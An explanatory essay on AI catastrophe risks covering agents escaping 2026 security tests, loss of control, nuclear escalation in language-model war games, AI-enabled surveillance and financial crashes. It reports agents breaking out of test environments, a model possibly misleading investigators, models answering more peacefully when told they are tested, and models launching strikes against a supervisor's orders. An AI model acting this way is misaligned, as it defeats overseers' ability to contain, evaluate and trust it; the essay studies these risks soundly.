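Sceptics can point out that all these incidents took place in security tests, where the developers had asked the models to hack something and had removed safeguards that their customers' models have. OpenAI later found that the instructions and controls it uses in ChatGPT could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in the same test more than 100-fold. Anthropic likewise thinks that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. On this view, the lesson is that developers should contain their security tests better.

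The obvious reply is that the barriers failed. A developer usually runs its most capable models in training and testing first, before it knows what they can do, so keeping track of them matters most there. OpenAI had tried to isolate its agents and wrongly believed it had succeeded. It also says that its current monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in, but it wasn't running them on that test. The reply fits the other two cases less well. Anthropic and its partner had left a way out of the test environment without checking for it. AISI had deliberately given its agents a way out, but misjudged what they would do outside.

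The incidents are strong evidence that leading developers did not have reliable control of their agents during tests between January and July 2026, though they provide little evidence about how often released products will behave this way. Better models will be harder to contain with the same controls. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. It does seem to be a major warning shot, but the suggestion that it may be the last is a guess, since smaller accidents may well continue.

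### Gradual loss of control

People could also lose control of AI slowly, by handing over decisions until they can no longer take them back. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegation alone does not mean losing control. A government that uses an AI system to assess taxes still has control if officials can overrule the system, replace it with another, or do the work themselves. The danger is that these options disappear because nobody practises or pays for them.

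The investigation of the 2026 break-ins illustrates this process better than the break-ins themselves, which are poor evidence for it because the agents took access that nobody had given them. Wijk and colleagues had far too many records to read, so they used AI agents to analyse them and often had to rely on conclusions they couldn't check in detail. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. The investigators also judged that they could not have done the same investigation in the time they had without AI.

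## War and nuclear escalation

Nine states have nuclear weapons, so governments could already cause a global catastrophe without AI. AI could make nuclear war more likely by leaving leaders less time to decide in a crisis, by giving false warnings or choosing the wrong targets, or by revealing where a country hides its nuclear forces. A race to build the strongest AI could also frighten the side falling behind into attacking first.

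### Famine after a nuclear war

Most of the deaths in a large nuclear war would probably come from hunger. Stauffer and colleagues cite *Global food insecurity and famine* (Xia, Robock and colleagues, 2022), which estimates up to five billion deaths. Soot from burning cities would rise into the upper atmosphere and dim the sun, so crops would fail even in countries that took no part in the war. Xia and colleagues modelled six wars that produce between 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot, then estimated how much food farms and fisheries could still supply.

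In the largest case, the United States and its allies fight Russia for a week with 4,400 weapons. CBS News' *Nuclear war between the U.S. and Russia* reports 360 million direct deaths and more than five billion from starvation. The direct deaths would be 4.5% of humanity, so this war passes the 10% threshold for a global catastrophe only because of the famine. A war between India and Pakistan could kill more than two billion people, about a quarter of humanity. The famine after the smallest war in the study would kill 255 million, about 3%.

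The figure for the smallest war assumes that international trade stops and survivors get just enough food. In practice, governments might share more or less food than that. CU Boulder's *Nuclear war would cause global famine and kill billions, study finds* (2022) reports that eating the crops now fed to livestock, or wasting less food, would make little difference in the largest wars.

A bigger dispute concerns the soot. In 2018, a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the US simulated a war between India and Pakistan and found that most of the soot would stay too low to cool the climate for long. Alan Robock, a co-author of the famine study, and his colleagues replied that the team had assumed too little burnable material. Nobody can settle this by experiment. The five billion figure comes from a very severe case and is not a forecast, but even a fifth of that toll would exceed 800 million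 deaths.

Wars without nuclear weapons also vary widely in size. The two world wars caused most of the battle deaths in wars between states over the past two centuries, so researchers describe war sizes as heavy-tailed. When they fit a power law to these wars, they usually get an exponent of about 0.5, low enough for the largest wars to dominate the expected loss. War sizes probably follow this pattern because wars escalate as each side responds to the other's commitments and allies join in. The record contains only about a hundred wars between states and no nuclear exchange, so nobody knows whether the pattern holds for much larger wars.

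### Less time to decide

A long-range missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a nearby submarine may take less than half as long. In that time, officers in the targeted country have to detect the launch, judge whether it is real and reach their leader, who may then have under ten minutes to respond.

AI could speed up the assessment of a nuclear warning and give a leader more time to decide how to respond. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would instead leave less time for decisions in a crisis, because it would speed up the automation of warfare. Both effects are plausible. If AI cuts the assessment of a warning from ten minutes to two, the leader gains eight minutes, but may lose them again if AI also lets the other side plan and launch an attack sooner. Each government then has a reason to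 prepare to act faster, although both would be safer if neither did.

Governments might eventually delegate the decision to launch nuclear weapons to automated systems. The Soviet Union built a system known as the "dead hand" to retaliate if a nuclear attack killed the country's leaders, though most accounts say a few officers in a bunker still controlled the last step. One reasonable argument for such a system is that a leader who is sure of retaliation has less need to launch on a doubtful warning. *Triple Risk* suggests that automation may appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. It also concedes that AI might make more rational decisions than people.

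### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported the launch of an American missile, followed by four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had a few minutes to tell his superiors what was happening. He reported a false alarm because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for rocket exhaust.

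Computers already made the first assessment in this case, and they rated the warning as highly reliable. A modern AI system that compared satellite and radar data within seconds might have dismissed the 1983 alarm sooner than Petrov did. *Out of the Loop Again* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) sets out the optimistic case, in which AI makes early warning more accurate. Fewer false alarms would mean fewer accidental wars, and fewer missed attacks would make a surprise attack less likely to succeed.

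However, Petrov doubted the alarm mainly because it did not fit his idea of how a nuclear war would begin. An AI system trained only on sensor readings would not have had that idea. Engineers also have no real attacks to train a system on, so they would have to use simulated ones, and the system might fail in a situation that nobody simulated, such as the reflected sunlight that caused this false alarm.

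Better accuracy also helps less than expected because attacks are so rare. Suppose a system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand, and the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million. Only about one alarm in a thousand is real. If engineers cut the false alarm rate to a tenth, about 1% of alarms are real. If a crisis then raises the daily chance of attack to one in a thousand, an alarm from the improved system has a 91% chance of being real. An AI system that reported this probability would be perfectly calibrated, but about one in eleven of these alarms would still be false.

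The numbers are invented, but tensions were high in September 1983 because Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks before the warning. Petrov also had good reason to doubt his equipment. An officer will find it much harder to overrule an AI system that has been right for 20 years, for the same reason that Uber's safety driver stopped watching the road. But it isn't clear how close the world came to war in 1983, because Petrov did not control any missiles and his superiors could have doubted the warning too.

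Targeting errors can also start or widen a war. In Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries operating largely automatically shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. The two countries were allies, so the mistakes did not escalate. The same error against a Russian or Chinese aircraft during a crisis could look like a deliberate attack, and the other side's automated defences might respond before anyone could explain the mistake.

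### Finding hidden forces

Nuclear deterrence depends largely on a country's ability to retaliate after an attack, known as a second strike. Countries protect this ability by hiding some of their weapons in submarines or on mobile launchers. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that AI-based intelligence could make these weapons much easier to locate, and that autonomous weapons might destroy them or their command systems very quickly.

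An attacker would need to be extremely good at finding and sinking submarines to destroy a country's whole fleet at sea. Suppose the country has ten submarines at sea and a rival has a 50% chance of finding and sinking each one, independently of the others. The chance that it sinks all ten is about 0.1%. If its chance against each submarine rises to 90%, the chance of sinking all ten is 35%, and at 99% it is 90%. So deterrence can survive a lot of progress in detection and then weaken suddenly. The assumption of independence may be too optimistic, because a new method that can find one submarine may be able to find them all.

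There is no public evidence that any state is close to this, and the country hiding its weapons can also use AI, for example to plan routes or design decoys. But the fear of detection could itself do harm. A government that thinks its missiles are vulnerable may build more of them, or plan to launch as soon as it receives a warning, which makes a false alarm like the one in 1983 far more dangerous.

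Better sensing could also help arms control by letting inspectors check how many missiles a country has or spot a secret build-up. But a system that can count a rival's mobile missiles can probably also find them in a war.

### Striking first to stop a rival's AI

A government may start a preventive war if it expects a rival to become too strong to resist later. AI could create this fear if leaders believed, rightly or wrongly, that the first country with superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental work) could dictate terms to everyone else.

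Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states can turn this fear into a form of deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, using methods that could range from covert cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. The threat of sabotage should discourage such bids. Hendrycks and his colleagues think the AI superpowers are already in this position, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. They propose combining deterrence with efforts to keep dangerous AI away from rogue actors and with ordinary economic and military competition.

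Around 2010, malicious software damaged machines in Iran's nuclear programme. Experts widely attribute this sabotage to the United States and Israel. No war followed, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also imperfect, because satellites can detect a missile launch but outsiders can't easily tell how close a company's software is to superintelligence. A state would have to act on a guess, and might attack a project that was years from success. States might also struggle to identify who was responsible for an attack. OpenAI took about a week to find out that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. If a similar break-in hit a national AI project during a crisis, the government might blame a rival within hours.

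*Against racing to AGI* concludes that nuclear instability and the other dangers of faster AI development are a strong reason not to race at all. Not racing would remove much of the motive for a preventive attack, but only if each country could check that the other had slowed down. Sabotage might keep the peace for a while between two cautious governments with good intelligence about each other, but it seems unreliable without both the caution and the intelligence.

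### Language models as national leaders

Researchers have tested how language models behave in a crisis by having them play the leaders of countries. In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), eight AI agents each led a fictional nation for 14 turns. They chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike. All five models in the study escalated in some form, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, are now obsolete.

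Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three newer models play 21 games against each other and against copies of themselves, over 329 turns. Each model led one of two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. Every turn, it announced its intended action and then secretly chose an action, which could be different. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, a side threatened a strategic strike, meaning one against the enemy's homeland.

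| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games with a strategic threat | Games with all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. To imitate the confusion of war, Payne's program sometimes replaced a model's action with a more extreme one, and both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars resulted from these replacements. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the totals count these accidents as the model's behaviour. The objection is fair for the last column, although Payne explains the accidents in the text.

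The scoring is probably a bigger problem. Each turn, the side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side that gained enough territory won. Models that escalated were to some extent just playing the game well. This may also be why the models never used any of the eight options for concessions, even when they were losing.

The scoring can't explain why the same model behaved so differently from one game to another. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne warns that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not be the only cause. Still, a model that seems restrained when tested without a deadline could give very different advice in a fast-moving crisis.

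*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) avoided the scoring problem by asking for single decisions. Eight models gave about 380,000 answers on 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. In those 76, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in between 8% of answers (ERNIE) and 23% (GLM), both Chinese models. Most of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9%, but it also chose no escalation more often than any other model.

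These rates look far lower than Payne's, partly because he counted whole games. His games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides made about 31 choices between them. If each choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half the games would include nuclear use.

Models' answers also depend on details that shouldn't matter. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and a model chose the same option each time on only 43% of the escalation prompts. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models the same decision in different languages. According to Jensen and colleagues, some recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

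Models also answer differently when they are told they are being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 current models how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average fell from 20.7 to 7.3 when the prompt began with a sentence saying that this was a test of alignment with human values, and all 20 models became less willing. The chance of winning had the most influence on 17 of the models without that sentence, while civilian deaths had the most influence on 12 when it was included. So if an army openly tests a model before buying it, the model may give more peaceful advice during the test than in later use.

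### Advice under human command

No country is known to have put a language model in charge of nuclear weapons, and Payne says nobody proposes it. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object that games between models are evidence about models but tell us little about crises that people control. They also plausibly attribute the escalation to the models' training data. Much of the published writing on nuclear strategy is about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, while leaders' private doubts seldom reach the training data.

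Rivera and colleagues had already suggested that leaders who are short of time may rely on an AI adviser and carry out its proposals with little thought, which in effect leaves the adviser in charge. Jensen and colleagues add that models can shape the assessments and options that reach a leader, even if a person makes the final choice. If an adviser leaves surrender or compromise out of the options it presents, the leader may never consider them.

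A 95% rate in a game can't be turned into a probability of war, but that doesn't show that the models' advice would be harmless. A few experiments suggest that it could be worse than what people would decide on their own. In *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), 107 national security experts and several models faced the same fictional crisis between the United States and China, and the models could be more aggressive than the experts. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that when Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models in simulations, models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

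None of these studies tests the most likely arrangement, in which a human leader takes advice from a model. The best experiment would give some teams of experts an AI adviser and others none, compare how far they escalate, and record how often the advised teams overrule the adviser. The low agreement between repeated answers suggests another danger, since an official who dislikes a recommendation could keep asking until the model gives the one he wants.

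*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that simulations could still help researchers study strategy by testing ideas about escalation across many scenarios, while people keep control of the decisions. That seems reasonable as long as the researchers check the results against those from human players.

### Promises of human control

In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have now made similar statements.

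The statement was a significant step for two rivals, but it includes no way to verify compliance and covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. A government could keep this promise and still let AI assess warnings, choose targets and write the list of options. In 1983, Petrov's superiors would have decided whether to retaliate, but the danger came from a false alarm in the computerized warning system.

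Autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets with little or no human involvement, are already a concern in the fighting in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. On 21 November 2026, the 128 members of a UN convention on conventional weapons ended a conference in Geneva without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty. They gave a group of government experts two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

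About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russian objections to the procedure forced several formal meetings to be cancelled that week. A month earlier, in a UN General Assembly committee, 163 states had supported a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument.

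Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as states did when they banned landmines in 1997. Such a treaty would probably come into force sooner, but without the countries whose weapons matter most. Any treaty would be hard to enforce, because an army can turn a remotely piloted drone into an autonomous one with a software update that no inspector would see.

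## Mass surveillance and lasting repression

Mass surveillance means watching most of a population, including people who aren't suspected of anything. A government can use it to find its opponents early and punish them before they organise. AI makes this cheaper, mainly because software can now do analysis that used to require a huge and loyal staff.

Repression may cause few sudden deaths, so Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, count the people affected. One of their examples of a catastrophe is authoritarian control over hundreds of millions of people. A drawback of this measure is that almost any harsh government of a very large country could qualify as a catastrophe, with or without AI. The better reason for concern is how long the harm could last, since a police state that nobody could ever remove would count as an existential catastrophe.

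### From collecting data to silence

Surveillance starts with data such as camera footage, phone locations, messages and payments. Gathering most of this data takes little AI, because phones and shops already produce it. Police then have to link the data to particular people, which AI can speed up. Facial recognition can compare a whole crowd with a database in seconds, while an officer with a photograph might take days to find one person.

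Analysis used to be the expensive part of mass surveillance. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 employees in 1989, roughly one for every 180 people, and more than 100,000 informants. Suppose a government today records an hour of speech a day from each of 100 million people. Listening to it all would take 12.5 million analysts working eight hours a day. An hour of speech is about 9,000 words. If a language model can read a million words for 20 cents, reading all the transcripts would cost $180,000 a day, or about $66 million a year. The model would make mistakes, and transcription and storage would add to the cost, but many governments could afford it.

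A system can also score people by how likely they are to cause trouble, such as by organising protests. Its predictions will often be wrong, because organisers are rare. Suppose one person in 10,000 is an organiser, and the system finds 90% of organisers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. In a city of ten million, it flags 900 organisers and about 100,000 other people. A fair court would reject these flags as evidence, but a dictatorship may use them anyway, because questioning the wrong people frightens them too.

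Police can act on a score by visiting someone, stopping them from travelling or detaining them. AI helps less at this stage because officers still have to make the arrests. But police don't have to visit most people if those people stop saying things that might lead to a visit. In June 2013, the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden revealed how widely the US government monitored the internet. The legal scholar Jon Penney later found that traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles related to terrorism fell abruptly that month, although nobody had threatened the readers. The study can't show why each reader stayed away, and there seems to be no good measurement of how much AI adds to this kind of fear.

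### The policing platform in Xinjiang

The best-documented system that combines these steps is in Xinjiang, the home region of China's mostly Muslim Uyghurs. Police there used software called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combined data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits and flagged people for investigation. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the police's phone app in 2019 and found that it flagged people who had stopped using a smartphone, avoided using their own front door or used an unusual amount of electricity.

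According to a leaked official bulletin, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang as suspicious during one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them, or 64%, to what the government calls education and training centres, and detained another 706 on criminal grounds. Many researchers estimate that the centres held at least a million people at their peak.

Much of the technology was fairly crude. Many flags seem to have come from fixed rules, and the system needed many officers to do the checks and visits. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reports that early versions wrongly marked some people as high risk and that police had orders to follow the platform without question. Xinjiang is therefore strong evidence that data systems can direct mass detention, but weaker evidence that AI makes it cheap.

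### Facial recognition and local unrest

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched 9,267 reported episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with local security agencies' purchases of facial-recognition AI. The agencies bought more of this technology in the quarter after unrest rose.

This makes it hard to measure what the purchases achieved, because the places with the most AI often have the most unrest. Beraja and colleagues addressed this by using local weather, such as thunder and rain, which affects whether unrest elsewhere in China also breaks out in a given place. In places with an average stock of police AI, favourable weather went with clearly more unrest. Where the stock was one standard deviation higher, this effect was about a quarter smaller. It shrank by at least half where police had also bought many high-resolution cameras, though cameras alone made no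 clear difference. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect either, which makes it less likely that the result merely reflects well-run local governments.

The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range from almost nothing to about a half. Only the weather was random, so other policing measures that came with the purchases could explain part of the effect. The study also counts events reported in the news, which can't show whether people were less angry or more afraid. Beraja and colleagues say their findings don't mean China's stability rests mainly on AI.

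*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025), a later study by the same team, lists 1,636 AI export deals between 2008 and 2021. China had the most, with 250, followed by the United States with 215. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy AI from China in years when they had unrest, but mature democracies were not. Imports of other advanced technology from China did not follow this pattern.

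These purchases coincided with a decline in democratic institutions, but leaders who are already weakening those institutions would probably want the technology anyway. The count also doesn't show how buyers used the technology, and the average mature democracy made about twice as many deals overall as the average country in the other group. Individual cases are more direct evidence of repression. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) summarises a news report that Uganda used facial recognition from the Chinese company Huawei to crack down on dissent after anti-government protests.

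### Language models in censorship and courts

Censorship helps surveillance because people can't easily organise if they can't find others who share their views. A 2013 study of Chinese social media by Gary King and two colleagues found that censors often left criticism of the government alone but removed posts that might lead people to organise.

Ryan and colleagues find that AI now does much of the work of online censorship in China, scanning posts and deleting banned ones within seconds. Platforms can also make a post hard to find without deleting it and promote approved posts instead, which makes official views seem more popular than they are. Chinese law requires companies to censor their own users. Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance have built AI censorship tools and sell them to smaller firms, which lowers the government's costs and means it doesn't have to develop all the tools itself.

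The companies still employ human reviewers because software struggles with satire, coded speech and sudden changes in what the party allows. In more than 100 job advertisements that Ryan and colleagues examined, employers asked for qualities such as political judgement. Better language models will probably reduce the need for these reviewers. Most commercial models are poor at minority languages, so the Chinese state is supporting models for Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, with the stated aim of monitoring what people say in those languages.

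Developers also have to build censorship into the models themselves. A national standard requires them to drop any source of training data with more than 5% "illegal or undesirable" content, and to test each model with at least 2,000 questions covering 31 categories of risk. A person who asks such a chatbot about a banned subject may get a bland answer and never realize that information was left out.

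In the courts, AI can also put pressure on officials. A prosecutor in Shanghai who wants to be more lenient than an AI system recommends must give an explanation and complete an approval form for a superior. An official who might once have quietly dropped a case now leaves a record. Ryan and colleagues think that AI worsens the existing dangers of Chinese justice but doesn't create new ones. That seems fair, since the conviction rate was already 99.7% in 2024.

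### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Democratic governments can use the same technology, and in 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic publicly disputed who sets the limits. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for "all lawful purposes", but the company would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that President Donald Trump then told federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled it a supply-chain risk.

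On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled the label illegal and found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. A month later, an appeals court upheld a separate exclusion under a broader law, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026). The appeals court accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably worry about software that might not perform a lawful task. Both cases were about how the government may treat a supplier, so neither settled how far it may use AI to watch Americans.

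A company's refusal is weak protection. Huamani (2026) reports in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon just hours after the government acted against Anthropic. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that Congress should protect people's privacy by law rather than leave it to private contract talks. This is a good point, because a lot of surveillance counts as "lawful". For instance, American agencies can buy location records from data brokers without a warrant, and AI could combine scattered records like these into a detailed profile of almost anyone.

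### Could AI make a dictatorship permanent?

Dictatorships can end through revolt, defection by the security forces, a succession crisis or defeat by a foreign power. Some researchers worry that AI could prevent all four. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed 68% of them, popular uprisings 11% and foreign intervention 5%. In many of these cases the regime survived under a new leader.

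To become permanent, a regime would have to block nearly every way it could end. Suppose a dictatorship has a 5% chance of ending each year, divided equally between the four causes. Half of such regimes would end within about 14 years. If AI completely removed three of the causes, half would still end within 55 years. To have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, a regime would need a total yearly risk of ending below 0.07%.

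Surveillance makes revolt harder by exposing organisers, but the effect that Beraja and colleagues measured is far too small to make revolt impossible. Protests can also spread without much organisation. In November 2022, people in many Chinese cities demonstrated against COVID-19 lockdowns, although China has more surveillance cameras than any other country. The government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. Police later used phone data to trace some of the protesters, which may discourage future protests.

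The loyalty of the security forces probably matters more than surveillance. The Stasi knew a great deal about East Germany's opposition, but when about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig on 9 October 1989, the armed forces waiting there did not attack. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. AI could let a ruler watch officers as closely as citizens, which would make coups harder to plan, and autonomous weapons could replace soldiers who might refuse to fire. AI's effect on the security forces could be its largest, because coups are the most common way for dictators to fall. But no country has a police force or army that works without people. Chinese police departments that bought facial recognition hired fewer officers a year later, but they still hired some. The engineers who run an automated force could also turn against the ruler. The AI itself might refuse an order, as Claude reportedly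 did with some government requests, though a dictator would presumably look for a model that complies.

A regime can survive its ruler's death without AI, as North Korea's has twice by passing power within the ruling family. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in 2022 that very advanced AI could preserve a set of goals exactly and enforce them long after the people who chose them were dead. The AI would have to follow those goals reliably for centuries, but in July 2026 leading developers couldn't keep their agents confined to a test. A dictator who gave such a system real power could lose control to it.

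Surveillance doesn't protect a regime from invasion, although nuclear weapons may. A regime could also fall behind its rivals economically. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) suggests that censorship and surveillance harm creativity but provide more data for AI research, so they could either increase or reduce innovation overall. Evidence from China suggests that surveillance can help. Within two years of a first security contract that followed local unrest, facial-recognition firms had produced about 49% more software, including products for ordinary commercial customers. But this is only one industry, and it is unusually likely to benefit because it depends on the data that surveillance produces.

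A global dictatorship would have no foreign rivals, so it is the most likely kind to last, but also the hardest to establish. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* rates AI-enabled totalitarianism as low in plausibility and moderate to high in severity, and considers a smaller rise in authoritarianism more likely. These ratings are based on intuition, but they seem about right. AI is more likely to prolong repressive governments by decades than to make one permanent, but even decades more repression would be terrible for the people living under it.

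### The vulnerable world argument

Surveillance might also prevent a catastrophe. In a 2019 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the vulnerable world hypothesis. It holds that if technology keeps advancing, some discovery will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at preventive policing and global governance. He defined devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or a drop of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade.

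Bostrom's best-known example is an imaginary world in which people can make nuclear bombs at home from simple materials. Governments couldn't ban the materials, and among billions of people a few will always want to kill as many others as possible. If a million people were able to do this, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of trying in a given year, the chance that at least one would try that year would be 63%. Education and the threat of punishment might reduce this somewhat, but police would have to stop almost every attempt in advance, which might require monitoring everyone all the time. Bostrom imagined that people would wear devices with cameras and microphones, and that AI would check the recordings and alert a human officer to anything suspicious.

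Bostrom argued that if the world really is vulnerable in this way, people who reject surveillance have to accept the disaster or find another way to prevent it. He did not claim that the hypothesis was true or that governments should build this system now, and he accepted that a tyrant could abuse it. But he saw some value in preparing the capacity beforehand, because a government that waits for the dangerous discovery may be too late to build the system. Engineered pathogens are probably the closest real example of such a discovery.

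Critics reply that whoever runs such a system could become the greater danger. Governments have killed far more people than terrorists. A state can also watch its citizens while running a secret weapons programme, as the Soviet Union did.

Permanence is just as serious a problem, because the surveillance would have to be almost perfect and could never stop. If it blocked 99% of the attempts in the example above, the chance of an attack would fall to about 1% a year, which still adds up to 63% over a century. A government could therefore always argue that it was too early to switch the system off. Martin warns that surveillance needed against rogue actors could gradually expand to other purposes. Democracies have sometimes reversed such measures. Congress ended the US government's bulk collection of phone records in 2015, after an official review board found no case in which the program had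 made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation. That reversal depended on a leak, a free press and an elected legislature, and constant monitoring of everyone could weaken all three.

Less intrusive measures might also prevent most attacks. Governments can watch the companies that sell custom DNA instead of every citizen, and better vaccines protect people without monitoring anyone. Software can also search records for a specific danger and show officials only the matches. Controls on suppliers work only if an attack involves a step that is hard to do in secret, and Bostrom designed his imaginary bomb to have no such step. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether attacks with real technologies will involve one. An attack with a pathogen still does, because it requires materials and laboratory skill. If that changes, the case for surveillance will be stronger, but police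 will still have to pick out the few real attackers from a very large number of false alarms.

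## Financial crashes and economic collapse

A financial crash is a sudden, large fall in the prices of assets such as shares, bonds or houses. It becomes an economic collapse if firms then lose their credit and customers, and many people are out of work for years. AI could contribute if trading programs all sell at once, if an investment boom in AI fails, or if AI cuts wages faster than new work appears. Because a trading crash can take minutes and a fall in wages can take a decade, safeguards against one offer little protection from the other.

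### Falling prices and forced sales

Investors who borrow to buy shares may have to sell them when prices fall. Suppose a fund owns $100 million of shares, paid for with $25 million of its own money and $75 million of debt. Its leverage, the ratio of its assets to its own money, is 4. If prices fall by 5%, the shares are worth $95 million and the fund's own money shrinks to $20 million. If its lenders won't accept leverage above 4, it can now hold only $80 million of shares and has to sell $15 million, three times what it lost.

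Those sales lower the price again. Suppose many funds hold the same shares, and their forced sales after each 1% fall push the price down by another 0.6%. The first 5% fall then leads to further falls of 3%, 1.8% and so on, for a total of 12.5%. This is the branching formula with R at 0.6. At a leverage of 5, each fund would have to sell a third more, R would be 0.8 and the total fall would be 25%. At a leverage of 6, R would reach 1, and the selling would end only when outside buyers stepped in or the funds ran out of shares. The example is simplified, since real funds have less to sell in each round.

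All of this can happen without AI, but AI could strengthen the loop by making traders faster and more alike. Funds that rely on the same model will tend to sell the same shares at the same time. Lending can go wrong in a similar way. If most banks assess borrowers with the same credit model, a firm that one bank turns down will struggle to borrow elsewhere. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank in California withdrew $42 billion in a day, and AI agents that manage companies' cash might withdraw deposits even faster.

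### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and mostly recovered within about half an hour. According to the two US regulators that investigated, a fund company started a program at 2:32 pm to sell $4.1 billion of futures contracts tied to a share index. The program set its sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose computers trade within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and soon traded them back and forth with each other. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster, although few new buyers had arrived.

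The futures fell 3% in the four minutes from 2:41. At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds, and when trading resumed, buyers returned. Individual shares took longer to recover because many automated traders had withdrawn, and a few large companies' shares briefly sold for one cent. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down about 9%, and roughly $1 trillion of market value had disappeared. Most prices were back to normal by 3 pm, and the Dow closed about 3% down. The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

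A five-second pause worked because nothing had happened to the companies themselves. US exchanges now stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the main index falls 7%, and again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%. These circuit breakers stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. They can also backfire. China introduced similar rules in January 2016, with limits of 5% and 7%, and dropped them within a week because investors rushed to sell before trading stopped.

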